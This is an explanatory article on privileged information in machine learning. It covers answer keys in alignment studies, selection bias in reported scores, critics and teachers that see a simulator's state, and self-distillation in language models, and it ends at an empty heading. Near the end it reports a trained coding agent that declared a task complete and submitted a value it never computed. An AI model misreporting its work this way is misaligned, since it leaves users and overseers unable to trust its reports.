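# Privileged Information in Alignment Research: Answers Available in Development but Not in Use

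## What privileged information is and how it can inflate a result

In machine learning, privileged information is any signal that people have while training or developing a system but that the finished system, or the person who later applies the method, will lack. For example, a robot can practise in a simulator that supplies the exact position of every object, then work from a camera alone. A researcher can tune a method for supervising very capable AI systems by checking answers against a key, even though the tasks the method is meant for have no key. Both practices are common in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Using the simulator is mostly harmless, but tuning against the answer key can overstate how accurate a method will be in use by two or three points under ordinary assumptions.

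### Labels, rewards and preferences

In most machine learning, a developer collects inputs with their correct outputs, called labels, and an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs match the labels well. A model can do well on these examples simply by memorising them, so researchers divide their data. They fit the parameters on a training set. They then use a validation set to compare versions of the model that differ in settings the algorithm does not adjust, such as the length of training, and keep the best one, a step called model selection. They use the test set only at the end, to measure the score they publish. A held-out set is data kept apart from both training and model selection. The ground truth is the correct label, or whatever else serves as the standard for judging a result, and an oracle is any source in an experiment that returns the ground truth.

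In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment step by step and receives a reward, a number that scores what it did, instead of being given the correct output. The state is the full condition of the environment at a given moment, and the observation is the part of it that reaches the agent. The policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns observations into probabilities of actions. Training makes actions that led to high reward more likely. Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained language models this way in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*. The model writes a block of code, and the environment runs it and returns the output. After the last turn, a test program inspects the state of the environment and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. The model sees only the outputs, not the state that the test program inspects.

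No such test program exists for much of what people want from a chatbot. Developers therefore rely on human judgement, using a procedure that *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) describes as the standard way to align current models. People compare several responses to the same query, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they will prefer. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model rates highly.

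To get from comparisons to ratings, developers usually use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

where exp is the exponential function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response that leads by 1 wins in 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 2 wins in 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives the choices people actually made the highest probability it can. The Bradley–Terry model thus has human inconsistency built into it: people sometimes pick the worse response, and they do so more often when the two are close.

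### A teacher whose remarks end with the lesson

The term "privileged information" comes from Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*. Vapnik had earlier written of "hidden" information, and the two switched to "privileged" because they thought it closer to the core idea. They modeled the idea on human teaching, where a good teacher gives a student explanations, comments and comparisons along with the right answers, and the student later has to manage without this help.

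An ordinary training set consists of pairs (x, y), an input and its label. Vapnik and Vashist used triplets (x, x*, y), where x* is a teacher's remark about the example. The finished classifier takes only x. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of a rule that predicts, before an operation, how the patient will be three weeks after it. Records of past patients include complications during surgery and symptoms in the following weeks, which can help to shape the rule even though a surgeon doesn't have this information before operating. In another of their examples, x is a biopsy image and x* is a pathologist's written report. For an experiment on telling blurry handwritten 5s from 8s, an independent expert wrote poetic descriptions of the digits, which became 21 numerical features with names like "two-part-ness" and "aggressiveness" (Gavrilov,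 2012, *SVM+*). One description compared the digit to a forty-year-old "sportsman or a warrior", according to Garg's notes on a lecture by Vapnik (2013, *Learning with nontrivial Teacher*).

Vapnik uses the support vector machine, an algorithm that separates two classes by a boundary, to explain how remarks can help even when they are unavailable at test time. When the classes overlap, no boundary gets every training example right, so the algorithm must estimate how far to let each example stray, called its slack. With N coordinates for the boundary and ℓ examples, it must estimate N + ℓ unknowns from ℓ observations. If an oracle supplied the correct slacks, only the N coordinates would remain unknown, and the bound on the classifier's excess error would shrink in proportion to 1/ℓ instead of 1/√ℓ. Vapnik and Izmailov estimate that 320 training examples with the correct slacks would give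 a guarantee of the same order as 100,000 without them.

They add that no real teacher can do this, because none knows the slacks. A real teacher can only offer remarks that the algorithm uses to estimate the slacks, and the speed-up then depends on how good the remarks are. They used the oracle to make their argument, but their proposed method had to work without it. Alignment studies do not always keep such an oracle as separate from the method they propose.

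### Training-only and research-only information

Training-only information is privileged information that is available every time someone applies the method, though the finished system does not need it. For example, an apprentice cook can learn to judge a roast by touch by pressing the meat, guessing its temperature and checking a thermometer. The trained cook works without the thermometer, but every new apprentice will have one. The surgical records are training-only information, since any hospital that wants such a rule has records of past patients. So is the full state of a simulator, which is available to whoever trains the next robot.

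Suppose a team has a method for estimating the size of street demonstrations from photographs. Nobody knows exactly how many people attend a demonstration, so the team tests the method on football crounds, where turnstiles give an exact count. The method has ten versions, and for each match the team reports the version that came closest to the turnstile count. The average error will look very small, but someone using the method on a demonstration has no such count and can't tell which of the ten estimates to believe. The turnstile count is research-only information, meaning privileged information that exists only because the study used cases with known answers, and that is missing when someone uses the method in practice.

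Training-only information differs from research-only information in that a person applying the method to its intended problem would have it when the method needs it. The same kind of signal can fall in either category. Correct labels are training-only information for a company that builds a spam filter, because the company can pay people to label more mail, but they are research-only in a study of how to supervise models on questions that no human can judge.

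Researchers may still use an answer key to score a method. The crowd team can use the turnstile count to measure its method's final error, provided that the count influences nothing else. Without any ground truth, an experiment would yield no score. Burns and colleagues used weak models to supervise stronger ones, as a stand-in for humans supervising superhuman systems. They say in a footnote that correct labels will not exist for tasks beyond human evaluation, but that they allow themselves such labels "for scientific and evaluation purposes". The same footnote discloses that they checked results against the ground truth many times while improving their methods, and that they held out their largest model and about half of their language tasks throughout. The disclosure matters because a researcher who looks at the score, changes the method and looks again has started using the answer key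 to choose the method.

### Four places where the truth can enter

Ground truth can enter a study as a training input, as the reward or label used for training, in model selection, or through the choice of tasks. Its effect on the reported number depends on where it enters.

An extra input inflates a result most when researchers forget to remove it before testing. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015) describes an experiment in which the teacher's explanations were clean versions of the features that the classifier would ordinarily receive. Accuracy was 90% with the explanations in both training and testing, 68% with ordinary features throughout, and 70% for a student that learned from the explanations but was tested without them. Reporting the 90% would overstate the usable system's accuracy by 20 points. In another experiment, the explanation was each example's exact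 distance from the true boundary, and the same three figures were 96%, 88% and 95%, so the student kept nearly all of the benefit. A score taken without the extra input accurately reflects the finished system, and it can even be lower than before training, as Su and colleagues found for some agents that learned to imitate a better-informed copy of themselves. However, it doesn't show whether the next user will have that input for training.

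When the truth serves as the reward or label, the reported number is a score under perfect supervision, which real supervision can at best approach. For example, a program that stands in for a human judge and answers every preference question by comparing the true rewards will always pick the better response. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person would pick the worse one in 27% of comparisons when the rewards differ by 1. A learning method tested with the program is not exposed to those errors, so its result will usually be higher than it would be with human judges.

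In model selection, researchers train several versions of a model without correct labels, then use those labels to choose which version to report or when to stop training. Burns and colleagues themselves use the word "cheats" for this practice. The model did achieve the reported score, but a user without labels would have found that version only by luck.

The choice of tasks is the least visible of the four. A study that needs a score must use tasks with known answers, and these may differ from the tasks that matter. Burns and colleagues name two differences that could make their method look better than it is. Their strong models had already read a great deal of human-level work, which may have made good performance easier to draw out than it would be for superhuman knowledge. Strong models may also be less inclined to copy a weak model's mistakes than a human's. A study cannot measure the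 size of this bias from its own tasks, but the variation between tasks gives some idea of how much the choice matters. On common language benchmarks, strong models trained with the simplest form of the method typically closed about half the performance gap between their weak supervisor and a model trained on correct answers. They closed roughly a tenth of it when predicting human preferences between chatbot responses, the task closest to alignment practice.

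### The arithmetic of selection

Of these effects, selection lends itself best to calculation. Suppose a team trains k variants of a model, whose true scores scatter around their average with standard deviation s. The team has some signal whose correlation with the true scores is r, and it keeps the variant with the highest signal. If signals and true scores are jointly normal, a variant whose signal lies z standard deviations above average has a true score that lies, on average, r × s × z above average. The highest of k independent signals lies E(k) standard deviations up, where E(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. Hence

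expected gain = r × s × E(k).

Plant and animal breeders have used this relation for decades to predict how much they will gain by breeding from the best candidates. *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* gives it as the product of selection intensity, accuracy and the standard deviation of breeding values, where accuracy is the correlation between estimated and true value. Melchinger, Fernando and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes*, trace it to the statistician William Cochran and warn that it strictly holds only within a single population whose members all share the same correlation. Ten random seeds of one method fit that description better than ten unrelated methods do. An oracle has a correlation of r = 1, so r is the fraction of the oracle's gain that selecting on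 an imperfect signal achieves. Brogden (1949), in *A new coefficient*, notes that this interpretation requires the signal and the truth to be linearly related and to have similarly shaped distributions.

Suppose researchers choose among ten variants whose true accuracies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing with an oracle gains about 3.1 points over choosing at random. Choosing with a signal that has a correlation of 0.3 with true accuracy gains about 0.9 points. If the researchers used the oracle and their readers will have only the weaker signal, the published accuracy is about 2.2 points higher than the readers should expect.

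| Variants tried (k) | E(k) | Gain with an oracle | Gain with r = 0.3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

*Gains in percentage points, for true scores with a standard deviation of 2 points.*

A correlation of 0.3 may sound abstract, but it is about what forty labelled validation examples provide. At an accuracy near 80%, a score measured on forty examples has a chance error of some 6.3 points, which swamps a true spread of 2. With 400 examples the correlation rises to about 0.7, and with 4,000 to 0.95, close to an oracle. (These figures treat the variants' chance errors as independent. If all variants answer the same questions, some of the error cancels and the correlation is higher.)

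Early research on privileged information ran into this problem. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, repeated a digit experiment that Vapnik and co-workers had published in 2009, and noted that its validation set was so large that model selection was close to optimal. In their own test with a similarly large validation set, 4,000 examples against at most 400 for training, two schemes for weighting the training examples clearly beat the standard algorithm. They then tried more realistic splits, with the validation set twice or half the size of the training set. One scheme only matched the standard algorithm. The other kept an advantage when the validation set was larger than the training set, but overfitted when it was smaller.

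A held-out test set protects against only part of the problem. Suppose the team picks the best of its ten variants on 400 labelled examples. On those examples the winner will score about 4.4 points above the average variant, but its true lead is 2.2 points. The other half is luck, which a held-out test set removes. It does not remove the 3.1 points that an oracle gains. The variant the oracle picked will score that much better on any new data from the same source, but nobody could have picked it without the labels.

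Luck alone can quickly inflate results in public rankings. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes between two responses, which it converts into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a few favoured companies could test many private variants there and publish only the best one. In the paper's simulations, the expected top rating rises with the number of private variants, until a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger family that entered only one candidate. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports that Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model before one release.

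Those 27 variants were closely related, which limits the inflation. When chance errors share a common correlation ρ, their expected maximum is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). But the estimate of ρ depends on how the benchmark is resampled. For one family of models, *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* puts the correlation at 0.46 when resampling individual questions and at 0.92 when resampling whole subjects. The first value leaves 73% of the inflation in place and the second 28%. Outsiders usually don't know k, the number of variants tried, either, so no standard correction exists. A reader can discount a selected score only if the researchers report how many variants they tried, how widely the scores varied, and which signal they used to choose.

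## Robots trained in simulators that reveal the full state

Practising on a real robot is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so researchers often train a policy in a physics simulator and then transfer it to the robot. The simulator already tracks the position and speed of every object, so the training program can read these numbers directly. Researchers mostly give them either to a critic, a second network that evaluates the policy during training, or to a teacher whose behaviour the policy learns to copy. Either way, the finished policy runs without them, but a policy that copies a better-informed teacher can learn the wrong behaviour.

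### A critic with more information than the policy

A robot rewarded for picking up a cup may have taken the most important action fifty steps earlier, and the reward doesn't show which action that was. Actor-critic methods deal with this by training two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic predicts the return, which is the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. The expected return from a situation is called its value.

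In asymmetric actor-critic, the two networks receive different inputs. One round of training goes like this:

1. The policy acts in the simulator. At each step it receives only its history h, meaning its observations and actions so far, and chooses an action a. The program also records the reward r and the simulator's state s.
2. The critic, which receives s, estimates the value before and after each action. The program computes the error δ = r + γV(after) − V(before), where γ is a discount factor just below 1. A positive δ means that the action turned out better than the critic had predicted.
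3. The program adjusts the policy so that actions with a positive δ become more likely and actions with a negative δ less likely.
4. It adjusts the critic to make the errors smaller.

When training ends, the developers discard the critic and put the policy on the robot. The policy never received the full state s, so it loses no input when it leaves the simulator.

Pinto and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* and used it to train a Fetch robot to pick up, push and move a block, without real-world training data. On the real robot, the policy succeeded in all five attempts at each task. A policy trained with a critic that received only images failed all fifteen attempts. A policy that copied an expert succeeded three times out of five at one task and never at the other two. Five out of five is weak evidence of a high success rate,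 since a policy that works 55% of the time would succeed in all five attempts about one time in twenty, but the difference between fifteen successes and fifteen failures is too large to be due to chance.

Robot training still uses critics that receive information the policy does not. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) compares a critic that receives the simulator's state with one that receives the same 3D camera data and joint readings as the policy. The critic with the state led to faster learning and a higher final success rate in simulation.

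### Why the critic also needs the history

*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2022) points out that each image in the block experiments gave an unobstructed view of the whole workspace. A single image therefore contained practically everything in the state. The experiments showed that a critic learns more easily from a short list of coordinates than from pixels, but they did not test what happens when the robot lacks information it needs.

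Heaven-Hell, one of Baisero and Amato's test tasks, does test this. An agent comes to a fork with heaven on one side and hell on the other, and it can find out which is which only by first visiting a priest elsewhere on the map. If heaven is worth 1 and hell −1, with no discounting, an agent at the fork that has visited the priest can expect a return of 1, while one that hasn't must guess and can expect 0. But the state, which consists of the agent's position and heaven's location, is the same in both cases, so a critic that receives only the state must assign them the same value. If the agent has visited the priest in half of the runs that reach the fork, that value will settle at 0.5. Informed agents then get a positive error for the final turn, but the visit to the priest gets no credit, and the policy may never learn to make it.

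The share of informed runs also changes as the policy learns, and it depends on how long an episode has lasted. A state therefore has, in general, no single correct value for the critic to learn. Baisero and Amato prove this, and they prove that even where such a value exists, it is usually a biased estimate of the value that training needs. That value appears in the policy gradient, the formula for the change in the policy's parameters that raises the expected return fastest:

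gradient = E[ Σ γᵗ Q(h, a) ∇log π(a | h) ]

Here the sum runs over time steps t, π(a | h) is the probability that the policy chooses action a after history h, and Q(h, a) is the expected return after that choice. The formula requires values that depend on the history, but a state-only critic outputs values that depend only on the current state.

Their remedy is to give the critic both. The history determines what the agent will do next, and the state determines how the environment will respond. If V(h, s) is the expected return given both, then averaging it over the states that are possible after h gives back the history value:

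E[ V(h, s) | h ] = V(h)

For example, suppose an agent hasn't visited the priest and turns left 70% of the time. Its expected return is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if heaven is on the left and −0.4 if heaven is on the right. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 0, the correct value for an uninformed agent. The state-only critic from the example above would average 0.5. The same identity holds for Q, and ∇log π(a | h) doesn't depend on the state, so replacing Q(h, a) with Q(h, s, a) leaves the average gradient unchanged.

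Baisero and Amato compared the three kinds of critic on eight navigation tasks in which the agent has to gather and remember information, with 20 runs for each combination of settings. Only the critic with both history and state solved either version of Heaven-Hell. It also did best in two shopping tasks and matched the best alternative in the other four. The state-only critic was competitive in just one task. It failed completely in four, settled slowly on mediocre behaviour in the two shopping tasks, and collapsed partway through training in a cleaning task. For each method, they reported the settings that performed best. Choosing those settings requires only the simulator's reward, which anyone who trains such an agent will also have, so it doesn't inflate the results as it would if it required hidden labels.

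Baisero and Amato conjecture that the state helps because it is a convenient summary, which leaves the critic with less to learn about interpreting long histories. They argue that the benefit does not come from facts missing from the history, because the gradient depends on V(h), the value of the history, and no other value is more informative for this purpose. In theory, a random state drawn from those compatible with the history would work as well as the true one. If their conjecture is right, privileged information makes training faster and more reliable, but it cannot raise the best score that a policy could reach from its observations alone.

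Robotics researchers don't always give the critic everything that the policy acts on. *Look Forward to Walk Backward* (2026) describes a legged robot that walks backwards using a memory of the terrain its forward-facing camera has captured. The policy acts on estimates of the terrain and of its own velocity. The critic receives the true terrain and velocity but not the estimates, so its predictions can't account for errors in them. The resulting bias may be small, since Baisero and Amato expect a state critic to help anyway when the observations nearly reveal the state.

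### Slow learning and partial states

An unbiased gradient can still lead to very slow learning. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* that the standard asymmetric method can need a number of training episodes that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Finding a good policy from partial observations is computationally hard, and the method's computation in each round is roughly proportional to the data it collects, so it will need a lot of data too.

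Their remedy does more computation per round. The algorithm learns to estimate the belief, which is the probability of each state given the recent observations. It then updates the policy for every possible short history at once, using the critic's values averaged according to the belief. The number of episodes grows only polynomially, although computing time still grows somewhat faster. These are worst-case results for problems small enough that a program can list every state, so they don't predict how long a robot with a camera will take to learn. They also rest on standard assumptions about which problems are hard.

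A critic may not need the full state. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that the gradient stays unbiased if the critic receives the history plus any signal that depends on the state. The signal could be a reading from an extra sensor or the action a fully informed expert would take. The proof uses the same averaging step, with the signal in place of the state. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) relies on this result to train a controller for a free-floating platform whose thrusters can fail. Its critic receives only a description of the faults, and the finished controller handles them without a fault sensor.

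Any such signal is admissible, so the developer has to pick a useful one. Ebi and colleagues propose two statistical tests. The first, which can be run before training, checks whether a signal is related to the part of the return that the history does not predict. The second checks whether a critic predicts returns better when it receives the signal. They tried the tests on an artificial problem with a five-number state. The policy observed the first two numbers, while the reward depended almost entirely on the last two. Total test reward over the course of training averaged 106,000 without a privileged signal, 119,000 when the critic received all five numbers, and 123,000 when it received all except the third number, which was irrelevant. The standard deviation across ten runs was about 17,000, so the difference between the last two averages could easily be due to chance.

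On twelve benchmark tasks, partial signals often matched or beat the full state. However, the full state was slightly better in Heaven-Hell, and the critic without any privileged information did best in one memory task. For half of the tasks, Ebi and colleagues show only the best-performing variant of their method. This somewhat favours the new method, because it had more chances to score well than its competitors did. The scores are still attainable, since another developer with the simulator could choose a variant the same way.

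### What a student loses by copying a better-informed teacher

The other way to use the state is to train a teacher that acts on it directly, then train a student to predict the teacher's actions from the student's own observations. Learning from the state is much easier than learning from images, and the student gets an example to follow at every step. But the student's observations may lack information that the teacher acts on. The imitation gap is the resulting loss in the student's performance.

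Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, illustrate this gap with a one-dimensional "lighthouse" world, a corridor of 21 cells numbered from −10 to 10. The agent starts in the middle, and the goal is at one end, chosen at random. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks there in 10 steps. The student sees only one cell to either side but remembers everything it has seen.

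The student's best plan is to walk straight toward one end. After 9 steps it can see the last cell. Half the time the goal is there, one step away. Otherwise it is at the opposite end, 19 steps away. The average trip is therefore 9 + (1 + 19)/2 = 19 steps.

A student that copies the teacher does much worse. Until it sees an end of the corridor, it observes nothing that indicates where the goal is. In training situations that look like this, the teacher goes left half the time and right half the time, so the student's best prediction is 50% for each, and it moves at random. A random walk takes k² steps on average to get k cells from its start, so the student needs an average of 81 steps to move the 9 cells that bring an end into view. It then has 1 or 19 steps left, as before, an average of 10, for a total of 81 + 10 = 91.

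| Cells visible on each side | Copying the teacher | Walking straight to one end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 19 |
| 5 | 35 | 15 |
| 9 | 11 | 11 |

*Average steps to the goal in a corridor from −10 to 10.*

The calculation assumes that the student trains on situations it reaches through its own actions. If it trained only on recordings of the teacher, a first step to the right would always mean the goal was on the right, so the student would learn to keep going in the direction it started. It would reach one end quickly, but the recordings would include no examples of what to do if the goal wasn't there.

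Weihs and colleagues prove that this averaging happens whenever several states look the same to the student: perfect imitation gives it the average of what the teacher does in those states. They also tested a two-dimensional lighthouse task, training 25 students for each combination of the teacher's and student's range of vision. Students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher could see no further than they could, and much worse when it could see even slightly further. But the largest differences in vision did not always produce the worst students.

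Copying can be worse than doing nothing. In another of their tasks, an agent faces four doors. One gives a reward of 1 but requires a ten-digit code that the agent has to discover. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and their positions change each time. A teacher that knows the positions always opens the door with the reward of 2. A student that copies it picks one of the three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. Imitation scored −0.59 in the experiments, while reinforcement learning alone never found the code and scored 0. Weihs and colleagues scored 1 by combining imitation with reinforcement learning. Their algorithm estimates how well the student could reproduce the teacher's action in each situation, and relies on the reward where the student couldn't.

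A student that copies a teacher with access to the full state can fall short of the best possible policy even with unlimited training examples. Cai and colleagues construct a problem with a single decision, two states, two observations and two actions, where the shortfall can be nearly an eighth of the reward range if the observations separate the states half as well as perfect ones would. They also prove that copying is efficient when the previous state, the last action and the new observation always determine the current state.

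*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compares copying a teacher that sees the full state with ordinary reinforcement learning on three simulated walking tasks, where the student sees only the last three images. Copying kept up with reinforcement learning when the motors behaved predictably, but fell behind as the researchers added random noise to the movements. However, a teacher trained with extra motor noise sometimes produced a better student, probably because its actions changed less abruptly from one state to the next, so the student's mistakes about the state mattered less.

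When imitating an expert produces a poor policy, fixing it usually requires a reward. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, consider a learner that has only an expert's demonstrations and a simulator without rewards. In their example, an agent must choose between two doors, one hiding gold (a reward of 10) and the other a tiger (a penalty of 100). Listening at the doors carries a penalty of 1 and reveals where the tiger is. The expert already knows this and never listens, so a student that copies it opens a door at random and loses 45 on average. Listening first would earn about 9. The demonstrations contain no evidence about the penalty for listening, so the developers have to make an assumption about it.

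### Teaching only what the student can follow

Most earlier methods train the teacher first and correct the student afterwards. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) restricts the teacher instead. Two encoder networks convert the teacher's and the student's observations into lists of numbers. Training makes the two lists more similar when they come from the same moment and less similar when they come from different moments. Information that only the teacher has can't help to match the lists, so it tends to drop out of the teacher's list. A single policy is then trained on the teacher's lists by reinforcement learning and receives the student's lists at deployment.

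Mammadov and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks. In Corners, for example, the target is in one of the four corners of a grid, and only the teacher knows which. The table gives the teacher's score followed by the student's.

| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 1.00 → 0.24 | 1.00 → 0.12 | 1.00 → 0.28 | 2,187 → −268 |
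| Copying, with the student acting (DAgger) | 1.00 → 0.38 | 1.00 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 0.84 | 2,187 → −484 |
| Penalising the teacher for actions that are hard to copy (SITT) | 0.93 → 0.37 | 0.95 → 0.74 | 0.93 → 0.49 | 963 → 721 |
| RAIL | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 2,628 → 2,510 |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1,824 |

*Success rates for the first three tasks and total reward for QuarterCheetah, averaged over five training runs.*

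The student that copied recorded actions in Corners found the target 24% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the same information as the teacher, all the older methods matched or came close to the teacher's score, so the missing information explains the failures. They also checked whether RAIL removes the private information from the teacher's encoded observations. A separate network trying to read the target corner from those encodings was right 25.4% of the time, against 25% for guessing, though it could read the agent's position perfectly. When they let the reward adjust the encoders, private information leaked back in and the student's success rate in Corners fell to 28%.

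Reinforcement learning from the student's own observations, with no teacher, also solved Corners and TunnelVision every time, so in those tasks RAIL only avoided damage that copying the teacher had caused. RAIL did outperform reinforcement learning without a teacher in the other two tasks, where the observations are more complex. All four tasks are simulated, and Mammadov and colleagues offer no guarantee that a student will always be able to follow the teacher. The method also needs teacher and student observations from the same moments, which a simulator can easily supply.

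### Which score to report

The simulator's state is available only during training, so a success rate measured with the policy using only the robot's own sensors fairly reflects the policy's performance, however much the state helped it learn. This holds even if the policy copied its teacher badly, because poor copying lowers the success rate.

A score is misleading when researchers report the teacher's result as the student's. In Corners, this would turn a success rate of 24% into 100%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025) gives a less extreme example, in which a robot hand learns to use a screwdriver. In simulation, a policy that received privileged information did best, one trained with a privileged critic did noticeably worse, and one trained without any privileged information did worst. The paper labels the best policy an oracle, and it could not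 run on the real hand. A policy that used a history of joint readings came close to the oracle, which is the more useful result for someone building the robot. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) says the student must pass the final evaluation, and warns developers against accidentally giving it a privileged input, such as a terrain map.

Even a correctly measured score can mislead if the simulator is a poor copy of the world. Pinto and colleagues randomly varied the appearance of the simulated scenes during training. Policies trained without this variation were perfect in the simulator but failed all five attempts on the robot. The failure came from differences between the simulated and real images, not from missing state information, since the policies had no privileged inputs in either setting. Only a test on the robot could reveal this problem.

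When a task has no faithful simulator, developers can sometimes measure the missing information with extra sensors. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), the critic receives readings from additional sensors during training, and the policy later works without them. If neither a simulator nor a sensor can supply the hidden quantity, the critic has no privileged input, and the results will probably be closer to those of the ordinary method.

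## Language models taught by a copy that sees the solution

Developers of language models have large collections of problems with worked solutions. A model can use these solutions during training but won't have them when someone asks it a new question, so they are training-only information, like a cup's position in a simulator. If the model improves, it is hard to tell whether the solutions are the cause.

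### One model in two roles

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then draws one. If developers reward it for correct final answers, a solution of several thousand tokens gets a single score, which doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from them when all fail or all succeed.

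Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, replace the reward with a teacher that scores every token. The teacher is a copy of the student, so the method needs no larger model. They call it on-policy self-distillation, "on-policy" meaning that the student learns from its own attempts. One round goes like this:

1. The student receives a problem x, such as finding the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2, and writes an answer y.
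2. The teacher receives the problem, a reference solution z (here, 6x + 2, which gives 14) and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It writes nothing. Instead, the program runs the student's answer through it and records the probabilities it assigns to the next token at each position.
3. The program adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher stays frozen.

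The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the average over problems and answers of

(1/L) Σ D( p_T(· | x, z, y before t) ‖ p_S(· | x, y before t) )

where the sum runs over the L token positions t, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token. D measures how far apart they are. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all tokens of p_T × ln(p_T / p_S), which is zero when the two agree. Suppose the student gives "6x" a probability of 60% and "3x" 40%, while the teacher gives them 95% and 5%. The divergence is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.40) = 0.33, and training shifts the student toward "6x". Zhao and colleagues also cap how much any one candidate token can contribute, because differences in style would otherwise outweigh differences in mathematics.

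With the smallest model tested, self-distillation beat GRPO on all three competition benchmarks after the same number of training steps. Its answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, compared with 16,000 for GRPO. Within 100 steps, more than half of GRPO's batches no longer provided any training signal.

### Hints for agents

When the model is an agent that uses tools over many turns, privileged input can take other forms, such as the locations of hidden objects. In *Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024), a teacher model was given these locations in a text-based household game and corrected a student's moves. The student's success rate rose from 66% to 92%. Success was 73% when the corrections used very little of the hidden information, 91% at a middle setting and 5% when they used the most, a severe case of the imitation gap.

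In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model to learn from stronger commercial agents, which usually show their actions but hide their reasoning. They collected successful runs from a large open model, DeepSeek V3.1, and turned them into hints that only the teacher received. Each hint was either the full sequence of tool calls with their arguments, the names of the tools alone, or a summary written by the model in training.

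They tested two methods. One is on-policy self-distillation with a reward: the student attempts the task, earns a reward for success and pays a penalty for diverging from the teacher. In the other, π-Distill, the teacher attempts the task with the hint, and the student learns to reproduce its successful attempts without it. The objective is

J = α × J(teacher) + (1 − α) × J(student)

where α sets how much of the training goes to each role. The teacher also pays a penalty for actions the student would find improbable, which keeps its solutions within the student's reach.

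| Training method | Travel planning | Retail customer service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 3.4 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 27.5 | 23.9 |
| Copying the stronger model's reasoning and actions, then reinforcement learning | 32.3 | 29.1 |
| On-policy self-distillation with a reward | 37.5 | 27.3 |
| π-Distill, three values of α | 40.7–44.1 | 29.7–31.1 |

*Success rates in per cent on held-out tasks for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, averaged over three runs.*

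π-Distill beat a method that had access to the hidden reasoning. The results for both new methods use the best-performing kind of hint, which somewhat favours them. The most detailed hint was not always the best. In self-distillation, full tool calls worked best for travel planning but worst for Qwen3-8B in the retail task, where they pushed the teacher's predictions too far from the student's.

Reinforcement learning alone is a good control for the self-distillation result. Teacher and student share the same parameters, so without the hint their predictions would be identical, the penalty would be zero and only the reward would remain. The ten-point advantage in travel planning therefore comes from giving the teacher a hint. Penaloza and colleagues did not test an irrelevant hint, so the result doesn't show that the hint's content mattered.

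Su and colleagues got the opposite result with agents that write code to operate simulated apps. Qwen3-8B averaged 12.3 across eight success measures before training and 25.6 after plain reinforcement learning. Self-distillation alone lowered the average to 5.3, and reinforcement learning with a small distillation term left it at 12.3. One trained agent queried the wrong app function, declared the task complete and submitted a variable it had never computed. It had learned the teacher's two-step routine without the information the teacher relied on. The two studies differed in their tasks, hints and form of divergence, so it is unclear which difference determines whether distillation helps.

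### How much the solution adds

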